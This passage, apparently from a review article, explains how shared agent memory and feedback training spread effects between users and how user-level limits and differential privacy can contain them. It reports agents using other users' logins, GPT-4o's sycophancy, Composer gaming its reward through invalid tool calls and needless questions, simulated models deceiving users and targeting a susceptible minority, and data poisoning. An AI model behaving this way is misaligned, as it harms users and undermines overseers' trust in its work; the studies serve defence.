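Yang and colleagues then had a language model clean each entry before it went into shared memory. The model rewrote the entry to remove personal preferences and local definitions, or saved nothing if it couldn't separate them from the useful part. This cut the rate from 57% to 6% in Slack and from 71% to 33% on eICU, but only from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

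Cleaning worked less well on the databases because it left the saved code alone. In the hospital example, it would delete the sentence that defines "last year" but keep the query that counts back twelve months. The next user's agent would then copy the query with no explanation of the choice. Better software might find a definition like this, since it sits in one line of code. But a convention about how to organise the whole calculation affects every line, and cleaning barely reduced the rate for such conventions, from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III.

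### Notes that contain someone else's login

Agents also save login details, and an agent that uses the wrong person's login can change that person's account. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this risk in AppWorld, a simulated world where agents shop, send emails and pay bills. The study put 763 past logins from 99 users into one shared store. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the search returned at least one login belonging to another user.

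The agents seldom used these logins. Across 60 tasks, a DeepSeek model never acted in another person's account when the notes described earlier sessions, and did so three times when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Counting how often a store exposes other people's logins therefore greatly overstates how often an agent will misuse them.

To find out when agents misuse another user's login, the team set up a deliberately bad case. They removed the current user's own login for one app and added a single login from another user, worded as if it were the current user's record. Each of seven models then acted in the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. When the current user's own login was also present, the two models they checked almost never did so.

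Naming the owner in the note cut misuse from 92 runs to 1 across 305 pairs of runs. Both versions of the note recorded an earlier session that had logged into Gmail with a certain username and password, and they differed only in that one named the person the session was for. The position or grammar of the name seems to matter, because a label after the password worked much less reliably. It cut misuse from 28 runs to none for Grok 4.7, but only from 31 to 28 for Claude Sonnet 5. A general instruction to use only the current user's logins was also weak, with Sonnet still misusing the login in 25 of 35 runs.

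A wrong label undoes the protection. When every line named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek's model used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet did so in 19. With a different layout, the figures were 32 and 30. The name should therefore come from the signed-in session, not from a model's guess about whose login it is. Naming owners also reduced the number of tasks each model completed by three to five when its memory held only correct logins.

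Tests that check only whether the agent finished its task can miss this harm. In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another person's account. In one, it bought the right earbuds with someone else's saved card.

### Keeping notes with the right people

In *MemLeak*, Mudgal and colleagues (2026) traced leaks between invented users to pooled retrieval, in which one search covers everyone's entries and returns some that belong to other people. Lin and colleagues report that any one of three safeguards blocked these leaks. The software can give each user a separate store, search a shared store only for entries marked as the current user's, or search everything and check who owns each result before adding it to the prompt.

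All three stop the leak, but the last can leave the user with very few notes. Other people's notes may fill the search results, and the software then discards them. This happened when So and colleagues filtered notes after retrieval: misuse fell from 35 of 60 runs to none, but the agent had no notes left for at least 44 of the 60 tasks. Filtering before the search avoids this problem.

Whichever check a provider chooses must cover every way of reaching a note. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service that divided one customer's agents into groups. An agent that requested a note by its identifier could read another group's notes, because that part of the code checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The developers fixed the fault on May 31, 2026, and 36 further attempts to read another group's notes all failed.

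A shared note needs a scope, meaning the people and tasks it is for, as well as an owner. The research team's query has an owner but is still wrong for the reporting office. Wang and colleagues express this as a rule about sets. If A is the set of user–agent pairs that can read a note, G the set for which it is valid, and D the set that may see it without exposing its owner, then A must lie inside G ∩ D, the pairs that belong to both. The research team's query has a wide D, because it reveals nothing private, but a narrow G. A patient's diagnosis has a narrow D, even if it might be useful elsewhere. *Always-On Agents* (2026) adds that copying a note into shared memory may keep or narrow its scope but must never silently widen it.

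Somebody might poison a shared memory on purpose, which is another reason to review notes before sharing them. A person could approve a few dozen build fixes, but not everything that three hundred programmers' agents learn in a day. Wang and colleagues had a model go over the whole store after each round, correcting scopes and merging duplicates. With the cheaper of their two writers, this reduced the share of searches that found another user's preference from 1.3% to 0.9%, and the pass rate rose slightly. Because notes entered the store before this review, a bad one could still do harm in the meantime. ShareMem's two steps come before sharing, and they also keep the pool small. When the system only added notes, each of three MemoryCode tests ended with more than 460 shared entries. With ShareMem, the tests ended with 40, 17 and 1, few enough for somebody at the software firm to read.

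Notes should also expire. A workaround for a build error becomes a nuisance once the firm has fixed the error, and keeping a private detail that nobody needs any more risks a leak for no benefit. Lin and colleagues warn against deciding what to keep purely by how recently or how often the agent has used it, because a harmful note that the agent keeps using would then stay indefinitely. A fixed expiry date avoids that but also removes some notes that are still good.

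Deleting a note does not delete what the agent has made from it. In one experiment that the survey describes, agents kept turning their experience into new skills. Removing only the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing every skill derived from them recovered more. To delete everything derived from a note, the software has to record which notes went into which others.

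Such records can make deletion very destructive. The system LinEra erases everything the agent derived from a deleted message. When its agent summarised whole sessions at once, deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the notes, and its score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four messages at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the notes, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

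## How conversations and ratings change the model for everyone

Unlike shared memory, feedback training leaves no note that an administrator could find and delete. The provider checks the user's settings, selects conversations, removes personal details, turns what is left into examples or scores, uses them to train new weights, then tests the new model and releases it.

### Whose conversations count

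OpenAI trains ChatGPT on the conversations of people with personal accounts unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Opting out applies only to new conversations. OpenAI also doesn't train on temporary chats, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, while a setting called Keep Activity is on, Google can train its models on a user's chats, and human reviewers read some of them. Google disconnects the reviewed chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. If the user turns the setting off, Google stops using future chats for training, but it may still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

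Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 28, 2025) gave users of its personal plans a choice about whether their chats and coding sessions could train future models. If they agree, Anthropic keeps new and resumed conversations for five years instead of 30 days. Existing users had to choose by October 8 to keep using Claude. Anthropic presented this as a choice, but in Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm told its clients that Anthropic could now train on their data by default unless they opted out. The difference matters for anyone who clicks through a pop-up without reading it. The choice remains under the July 2026 policy, described in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, except that Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models its safeguards team works with.

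The default is reversed for business customers, and OpenAI extends this to its education and healthcare workspaces. Google separates customers mainly by whether they pay. It does not use prompts or responses from paid services to improve its products, according to its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. But its *Gemini Enterprise* terms allow it to train on Starter Edition content unless the customer opts out.

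Some organisations have a financial reason to agree. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes free daily tokens for eligible API customers who share their traffic, up to a million on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones. Customers with zero data retention cannot take part. The software firm could therefore reduce the cost of its help-desk chatbot by sharing its customers' conversations, if it has permission to share them.

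Rating a reply can override the ordinary data settings. When someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its article *Is my data used for model training?*. The business version of the article, which has the same title, applies the same rule to organisations whose conversations Anthropic would otherwise not train on.

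| Provider | Personal accounts | Business accounts | What a rating can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | No training by default | In the API's test page, the conversation so far, if the organisation has enabled the button |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user's setting allows it | No training by default | The whole conversation, on business plans too |
| Google | Trains while Keep Activity is on | No training on paid services | With Keep Activity off, the last 24 hours of the user's Gemini chats |

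If a nurse at the hospital clicks thumbs-down because Claude got a dose wrong, she also submits the rest of the conversation, including any patient details she pasted in. The hospital can disable the button for all its staff, which protects the patients but removes the easiest way for her correction to reach the people who train the model.

Under these terms, the hospital contributes almost nothing to training, but its doctors use a model shaped partly by strangers with personal accounts. If the ten accounts are personal and have training switched on, they influence the next model more than the hospital's two thousand staff do.

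### From a transcript to a score

Providers have far more conversations than anyone could read. Google's reviewers see a subset, judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Where a provider uses ratings, users partly determine which conversations are selected, and those who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats from the user's ID and uses software to filter or obscure sensitive data before training. Removing the ID doesn't hide whom the text is about. If a doctor with a personal account pastes in a referral letter, her email address is removed, but the patient's name stays unless the filter catches it.

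OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* compares a trained model to a teacher who explains ideas without reproducing the books she studied. But OpenAI also removes duplicate text from its training data to reduce the risk that a model will repeat it. This implies that a model can disclose text it was trained on, depending on what gets past the filters and how often the same text occurs.

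Suppose the assistant converts a dose wrongly and the doctor corrects it. The provider can pair her question with the right answer and train the model to produce that answer, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Or it can treat her reaction as a score and use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Since the doctor reacted to only one reply, the provider may also train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate replies they haven't seen.

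A correction carries much more information than a thumbs-down, which could mean that a stated dose was wrong, the tone was rude or the reply was too long. Both can mislead. A confident correction from someone who has misread a medicine label looks the same as one from a pharmacist.

Large providers combine several scores when training a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the reply. The weight given to each score affects what the model learns. In an invented example, a doctor asks for an opinion on a weak treatment plan. The main score gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while predicted user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%,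 with the same users and replies, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. The two replies tie when ratings make up exactly a third of the total.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Something like this happened to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that its responses were overly geared towards pleasing people. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

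The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It believes the ratings probably made this worse because users can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

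An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. That explanation fits how ratings work, because a user rates a reply just after reading it, before she has followed the advice and found out whether it was any good.

OpenAI also wrote in the earlier account that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood the April update to be the first with an additional reward based on those ratings. Both may be right if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, such as to choose training examples. Lowe considered it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

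OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused on harm by malicious users, not on a model that agrees too readily with ordinary ones. A small share of real users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results from users, a decision it later called wrong.

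The trial with real users was the weakest of these checks, although it may have looked the most realistic. OpenAI judged it by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A test of first impressions will show an improvement if training has pushed the model toward replies that people like at first sight.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24. OpenAI finished the release on Friday and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and also undid any improvements the update had made.

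OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to holding back a model over behaviour problems even when user metrics look good. It also planned an opt-in trial where users could give direct feedback before a release.

### Updates every few hours

A chatbot can also learn from users almost immediately. Microsoft put an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it down within a day, after users got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked. Some of the worst posts were not learned, because users could tell Tay to repeat their words. Even so, Tay shows the danger of letting what some users type affect what others see without an effective check.

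Cursor, whose code editor has AI built in, updates its models almost as quickly but tests them first. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) described how the company trains Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each time it shows a suggestion, the programmer can press a key to accept it. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next. The three noted that most other providers released new models every few months and trained them on fixed datasets or the work of paid raters.

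Their simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model trained on this reward should stay silent whenever its chance of being useful is below that, without anyone writing a rule for when to interrupt.

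Cursor improves the model with a method called policy gradient. The best direction in which to change the weights is the average of R × ∇ log π(a|s) over the suggestions the model makes, where R is the reward, π(a|s) is the probability that the model makes suggestion a when the code is in state s, and ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Training therefore makes each rewarded suggestion more likely and each penalised one less likely, in proportion to the reward. The formula holds only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new version quickly to collect new data.

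The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28% higher than before. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers did the same amount of work, they accepted about as many suggestions in total as before, with fewer interruptions. If they had previously accepted 25 out of every 100 suggestions and ignored 75, they would now accept about 25 out of 79 and ignore 54.

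By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar approach for Composer, an agent that edits whole projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor released a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the system collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of coding tests. Cursor releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline.

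In a comparison with an earlier version, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and replies came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, but the process runs several times a day and can add to them. They also come from what programmers did with the code, which is harder to influence with flattery than a thumbs-up rating.

Composer still learned ways to raise its reward without doing better work. It uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool request, so Composer received no penalty for it. Composer learned to send invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

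The second case was harder to spot because Composer was asking users questions, which a good programmer also does when instructions are unclear. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The reward did not discourage excessive questions, and the share of replies containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

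Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas a real programmer who wants the job done will complain. They add that this depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, and the GPT-4o episode shows why that condition matters. Programmers soon find out when code doesn't run, but a person who is told that her impulsive plan is brilliant may give the reply a thumbs-up months before she discovers otherwise.

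The speed of updates also affects how far an error can spread. OpenAI took about two days after finishing the GPT-4o release to see that something was wrong. On a five-hour cycle, nine further versions could have come out in that time, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. Frequent updates let developers correct a fault quickly once somebody has noticed it, but they leave less time to notice it before the next version is trained.

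Published examples of live training on this scale are still rare. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes an experimental open-source reproduction of the method with Continue, a free coding tool. The software recorded a suggestion as rejected if the programmer did not press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who stopped to answer the phone would have trained the model against a good suggestion. Such errors mostly average out over millions of requests, which is one reason live training needs so much data.

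Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. If it trained such a version only on the software firm's sessions and offered it only to that firm, the firm's habits would not reach other customers, though one programmer's habits could still reach her three hundred colleagues.

### Ratings from a susceptible few

Everyone who used GPT-4o that weekend got the same flattering model. Ratings can also teach a model to treat some people badly and the rest well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues found this in experiments with simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

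The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Another model played the users and gave ratings similar to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The conversations covered emotional support, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones. Within a few rounds, the model was telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users could not see the error message. It was also encouraging people to give in to urges they had described, such as returning to drugs.

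In the first experiments, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. For the emotional-support conversations, the researchers then made most users independent-minded, so that they rated sound advice more highly, while a minority depended heavily on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. It did so even when the descriptions did not directly call them gullible.

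A model that can tell susceptible users from others can treat the two groups differently, so ratings from the 98% who aren't susceptible don't necessarily protect the 2% who are. As an invented example, suppose everyone rates sound advice 0.7, while susceptible users rate harmful encouragement 0.9 and others rate it 0.1. Giving everyone sound advice produces an average rating of 0.7, and giving everyone harmful encouragement produces 0.116. Giving harmful encouragement only to the 2% and sound advice to the rest produces the highest average, 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.704. A provider watching average satisfaction would see it rise by only 0.004 and wouldn't notice the harm.

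Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the change either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original, because those benchmarks contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour. To find it, someone would have to read the model's replies to the kinds of user that appeared in its training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this filter caught lies but missed subtler deception, so the model stopped lying about failed bookings and started to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New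 York in such weather.

Attackers could exploit ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that feedback from a single ordinary user can change what a model tells everyone else.

### How closely the experiments resemble products

Both studies simplify what happens at a large provider. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model learned mainly from simulated ratings, while a product like ChatGPT also uses several other reward signals, has staff try out new versions and runs a trial with real users. The models were also small, although the team saw the same pattern in models with up to 27 billion parameters. The team ran no test on real people because of cost and ethics, but pointed to a study by Wen and colleagues in which human raters had in effect taught models to give misleading answers to factual and coding questions.

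Hillel and colleagues tested deliberate attacks on small open models and could not test the safeguards of commercial services. Their attacks worked best when the model had to choose between set answers. Free-form answers to factual questions shifted only at very high volumes of malicious feedback. A provider that checks where its ratings come from, or mathematically limits how much one user can change the weights, would be harder to attack.

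The risk of manipulation can also be greater in products than in the experiments. A real assistant may have months of notes about a user, which could make easily swayed users much easier to identify than a short description does. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Training methods have also become more powerful since 2024, and Williams and colleagues expected better methods to make manipulation more effective.

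The GPT-4o case shows that ratings can help push a model in a bad direction despite a major provider's safeguards, and the Composer case shows that a model can learn to exploit gaps in a reward built from users' behaviour. Nobody reported an attack in either case, or a model that singled out a vulnerable minority. It is therefore reasonable to treat general drift toward pleasing users as an established risk, and targeting and sabotage as plausible risks that nobody has yet measured in a commercial service. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence against targeting, because ordinary tests would probably miss it.

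### If providers never learned from use

Without data from live use, providers would have to rely on public text, paid raters and simulations. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. A simulated programmer may not change her mind halfway through, forget to mention a requirement, or get annoyed by a correct answer that takes too long. Cursor's Federico Cassano said on a podcast from the investor Sequoia Capital, *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, that models sometimes detect that they are in an artificial environment. If they behave differently there, results from the simulation are a poor guide to what users will get.

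Anthropic says it also uses real conversations because they make its safety systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. The software firm's security staff would benefit, but their own requests will seldom be among the examples because business conversations mostly stay out of training.

A provider can learn from use without training on it. OpenAI discovered the GPT-4o problem by watching early use and reading user reports, neither of which changes any weights. The same approach would work for the hospital's dose conversion. Once a few doctors have reported the mistake, the provider's staff can check the right figure in a reference book, write new examples with invented patients and train on those. The correction reaches every hospital, no patient's details enter the weights, and the ten accounts can't introduce a false conversion unless the checker also makes a mistake.

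This takes skilled people's time, so it suits errors that are serious and easy to verify. It would not have produced Cursor's better-timed suggestions, because nobody can look up when a programmer would rather not get one. For that kind of improvement, the provider has to learn from the reactions of many users, which it cannot check individually.

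## Limiting how far one user can move a shared model

A provider that cannot check every rating can still limit how much each account contributes to training. Suppose it collects a million ratings to train the next version of the assistant, and ten accounts each submit 500 high ratings for insecure code. If the provider uses at most 20 ratings per account, only 200 of those 5,000 remain.

A cap like this should be a fixed number rather than a share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models on data sets of different sizes, the largest more than 40 times the smallest, and found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). A rule that no account may supply more than 0.1% of the data would allow an account 1,000 ratings in a million but 10,000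 in ten million. Even a cap of 200 may be too high, since Hillel and colleagues needed only hundreds of interactions to change the small models they attacked.

### Simple limits and what they cost

A cap on ratings per account makes an attacker open more accounts. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) calculates how many accounts an attacker needs to manipulate a public ranking of language models by dividing the votes required by the votes each account may cast. By the same calculation, submitting 5,000 ratings under a cap of 20 would take 250 accounts. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) puts the cost of a phone-verified account on X at about $3 a month. At that price, 250 accounts would cost about $750 a month, which would deter a prankster but not a well-funded attacker. The cap also discards honest data. A programmer who rated 300 suggestions would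 lose 280 of those ratings, including some about code that nobody else works on.

*Gaming Consensus* also suggests letting only a random subset of users rate each item. If the provider used ratings from one randomly chosen account in a hundred, an attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts for the same effect. The provider would also lose 99% of the honest ratings, so this suits only services with far more feedback than they need.

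Removing duplicates stops users from gaining influence over a shared model by submitting copies of the same example. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) describes this problem in federated learning, where each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model. Participants with more examples usually have more influence, and anyone can get more examples by cloning the ones they have. But honest reports can also be near-duplicates. If fifty doctors report the same wrong dose in nearly the same words, the repetition is evidence of a real error, so the provider should count the separate accounts before deleting the copies.

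Fung and colleagues also showed that an attacker may need only a few accounts. They trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each holding images of one digit, and added fake participants who labelled 1s as 7s. One fake participant made the model misread 36% of the 1s, and two made it misread 96%. Only one honest participant had any 1s, so the two fake ones didn't have to outvote all ten. Similarly, ten accounts that praise bad code for an obscure software library might outnumber everyone else who ever rates code for it.

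The team's defence, FoolsGold, gives less weight to participants whose changes keep pointing in the same direction as one another's. It worked against several kinds of attack without an estimate of how many fake accounts there were. But it relies on honest participants having varied data, and fifty doctors correcting the same mistake may look as similar as fifty fake accounts.

Providers can also weight each account's influence by its record. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), every participant starts with full trust and loses some after each training round that makes the model worse. Honest participants who shared a round with an attacker also lose trust, though they regain it later. Starting new accounts at a lower weight would stop an attacker from opening ten and using them the same day. However, real newcomers would have little influence at first, and an attacker could still wait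 for the accounts to age.

Another approach changes how training combines users' contributions. Suppose five users' data would move one of the model's weights by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 92. The average is 20, almost entirely because of the last user, while the median is 2. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, gives about 2.3. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) describes the median and trimmed mean for hospitals that train a model together, along with Krum, which picks the one update closest to its neighbours.

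These rules assume that honest people mostly agree. *LEAN* (2026) calls it a critical weakness that they break down easily when people have legitimate differences. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) measured this problem in a different setting, where auditors combined figures from several sources to judge whether a model treated two groups equally. Even when no source cheated, taking the median of their results wrongly declared the model fair in 60% of the audits on one data set. A median would be just as bad for the assistant's rarer users. If three accounts in a hundred correct a children's dose and the other 97 never mention it, the median change is zero.

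People may also exaggerate in their ratings without meaning any harm, because they want the assistant to suit them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one rater who misreports can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that with k raters, any method that removes every incentive to misreport can produce a model k times worse than the best possible one. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either always follow one rater or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median rule that leaves a small incentive to misreport and, under extra assumptions, approaches the best model as the numbers of raters and ratings increase.

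### User-level differential privacy

User-level differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on one user's effect without anyone having to decide who is honest. Let D be the training data and D′ the same data with all of one user's records added or removed. Let M be the training procedure, which includes random noise, and let S be any set of models that training might produce. The procedure satisfies the definition if, for every such pair and every S,

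P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε (epsilon) limits how much one user's data can increase the probability of any outcome, and smaller values give stronger protection. δ (delta) is a small amount added to that limit, often less than one in a million. If both were zero, no user's data could affect the model, so it could not learn from users.

The unit that differential privacy protects matters as much as the privacy parameters. Developers more often apply it to single examples than to users, and Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind the Privacy Unit!* that this protects people unevenly when some contribute more than others. A doctor with 200 conversations in the data would have less protection than a doctor with two. User-level privacy covers everything from one account, but not necessarily everything about one patient, because several doctors may discuss the same patient from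 separate accounts.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh et al., 2024) describes a training method that limits how much any one user can change the model. In each round, the software picks a random group of users. For each user, it takes up to a fixed number of examples, calculates how each example would change the model's weights, and averages those changes into a single update. It then clips the update, shrinking it to a limit C if its overall size is larger. The software adds up the clipped updates, adds random noise in proportion to C, divides by the number of users, and applies the result to the model. Since training takes thousands of rounds, the software also has to account for the total privacy loss across all of them.

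With 1,000 users in a round and C set to 1, no user can move the average by more than 0.001, however extreme their data. If the noise added to the sum has a standard deviation of 2 for each weight, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.002, twice the most that one user could contribute. If 500 users all push for the same change, they can move the average by up to 0.5, which is 250 times the standard deviation of the noise.

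Once training is over, the provider can't weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the training data again. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore adds noise only when training the reward model. The assistant then learns from the reward model's scores with no further privacy loss.

### One account and ten accounts

S can be any set of models, including all those that recommend insecure code, so the inequality limits influence as well as disclosure. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this to prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve by changing only a few records. The proof adds the changes one at a time, and each can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε. If the same argument is applied to accounts, with δ = 0, an attacker who controls k accounts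 can multiply that probability by at most e^(kε).

Suppose a behaviour has a probability of 0.001 without the attacker's data. At ε = 0.5, one account can raise it to at most 0.001 × e^0.5, or about 0.00165. Ten accounts can raise it to at most 0.001 × e^5, about 0.148. The same formula gives these limits for other values:

| ε | One account | Three accounts | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00105 | 0.00116 | 0.00165 |
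| 0.5 | 0.00165 | 0.00448 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.00272 | 0.0201 | no useful limit |
| 4 | 0.0546 | no useful limit | no useful limit |

These figures are upper bounds. At ε = 0.5, ten accounts cannot raise the probability above about 0.148, and they may well leave it far lower. The attacks that Ma and colleagues tried achieved less than the theory allows, although they grew more effective as the attacker controlled more records. A positive δ weakens the guarantee further. With ten accounts at ε = 0.5, it adds about 227δ to the limit, which hardly matters if δ is one in a billion.

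To limit the combined influence of ten accounts as tightly as that of one account at ε = 0.5, the provider would need ε = 0.05 and far more noise. If it knew that the ten accounts had the same owner, it could instead treat them as one user.

The limit applies equally to honest users. If three doctors correct a dose conversion that the assistant gets right once in a thousand tries, their corrections can raise the probability of a right answer from 0.001 to at most 0.0045 at ε = 0.5. Private training is therefore good at learning what thousands of people agree on, but not what only a few experts know. Staff-checked corrections are better suited to rare, serious errors.

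### What it costs in practice

Levy, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with User-Level Privacy*, worked out how the error added by privacy protection shrinks as data grows. For the learning problems they studied, doubling the number of users halves the added error, while doubling the examples from each user cuts it by only about 30%. A provider with two million users could therefore train privately with much less loss of quality than the hospital could with its two thousand staff, which is a reason to pool users even from the point of view of privacy.

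Charles and colleagues tested private fine-tuning on a model with 350 million parameters, using two data sets. One held posts by 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow, and the other held news articles from 8,759 websites, each treated as a user. At every privacy level they tried, from ε = 1 upwards, the fine-tuned models predicted new text better than the original model. They didn't compare these models with ones fine-tuned without privacy, so the experiment doesn't show how much quality is lost by making fine-tuning private.

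The stated values of ε are also somewhat optimistic. The calculation assumes random sampling, but the team shuffled the data to save time, which can give weaker privacy. For the news articles, they also calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many websites as there were.

*Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) explains that a high cap on examples per user requires more noise to hide the heaviest contributors, while a low cap discards data. For one of the paper's two methods, setting the cap at the number of examples held by the median user worked well. On Stack Overflow, that was roughly 128 posts per person.

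Results for ratings look better, but most protect only individual ratings. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to ordinary training and leaves user-level protection to future work. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) measured the trade-off between privacy and performance on Anthropic's public preference data. The trained model's win rate was 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. If a user submits 20 ratings, an ε of 0.1 per rating can add up to 2 for that user, and an ε of 0.5 can add up to 10. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have also explored user-level protection for this kind of training.

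Private training also takes much more memory and time than ordinary training because it computes a separate update for each example, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out.

Google already uses private training for the small language models that correct typing and suggest the next word in Gboard, its keyboard for Android phones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes the latest system. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it with a policy listing the programs that may process it. Google's servers can decrypt the data only inside protected hardware that runs one of those programs. The programs are public, so outsiders can check that each one adds the promised noise.

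Google tested an English model trained this way against the one already in use, with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of suggestions that people changed stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and the privacy loss, measured in zCDP rather than ε, fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Part of the gain came from having all the uploads before training began, so the software could spread each device's contributions evenly. Over 5,000 rounds, no device took part more than three times, compared with up to eight under the old system.

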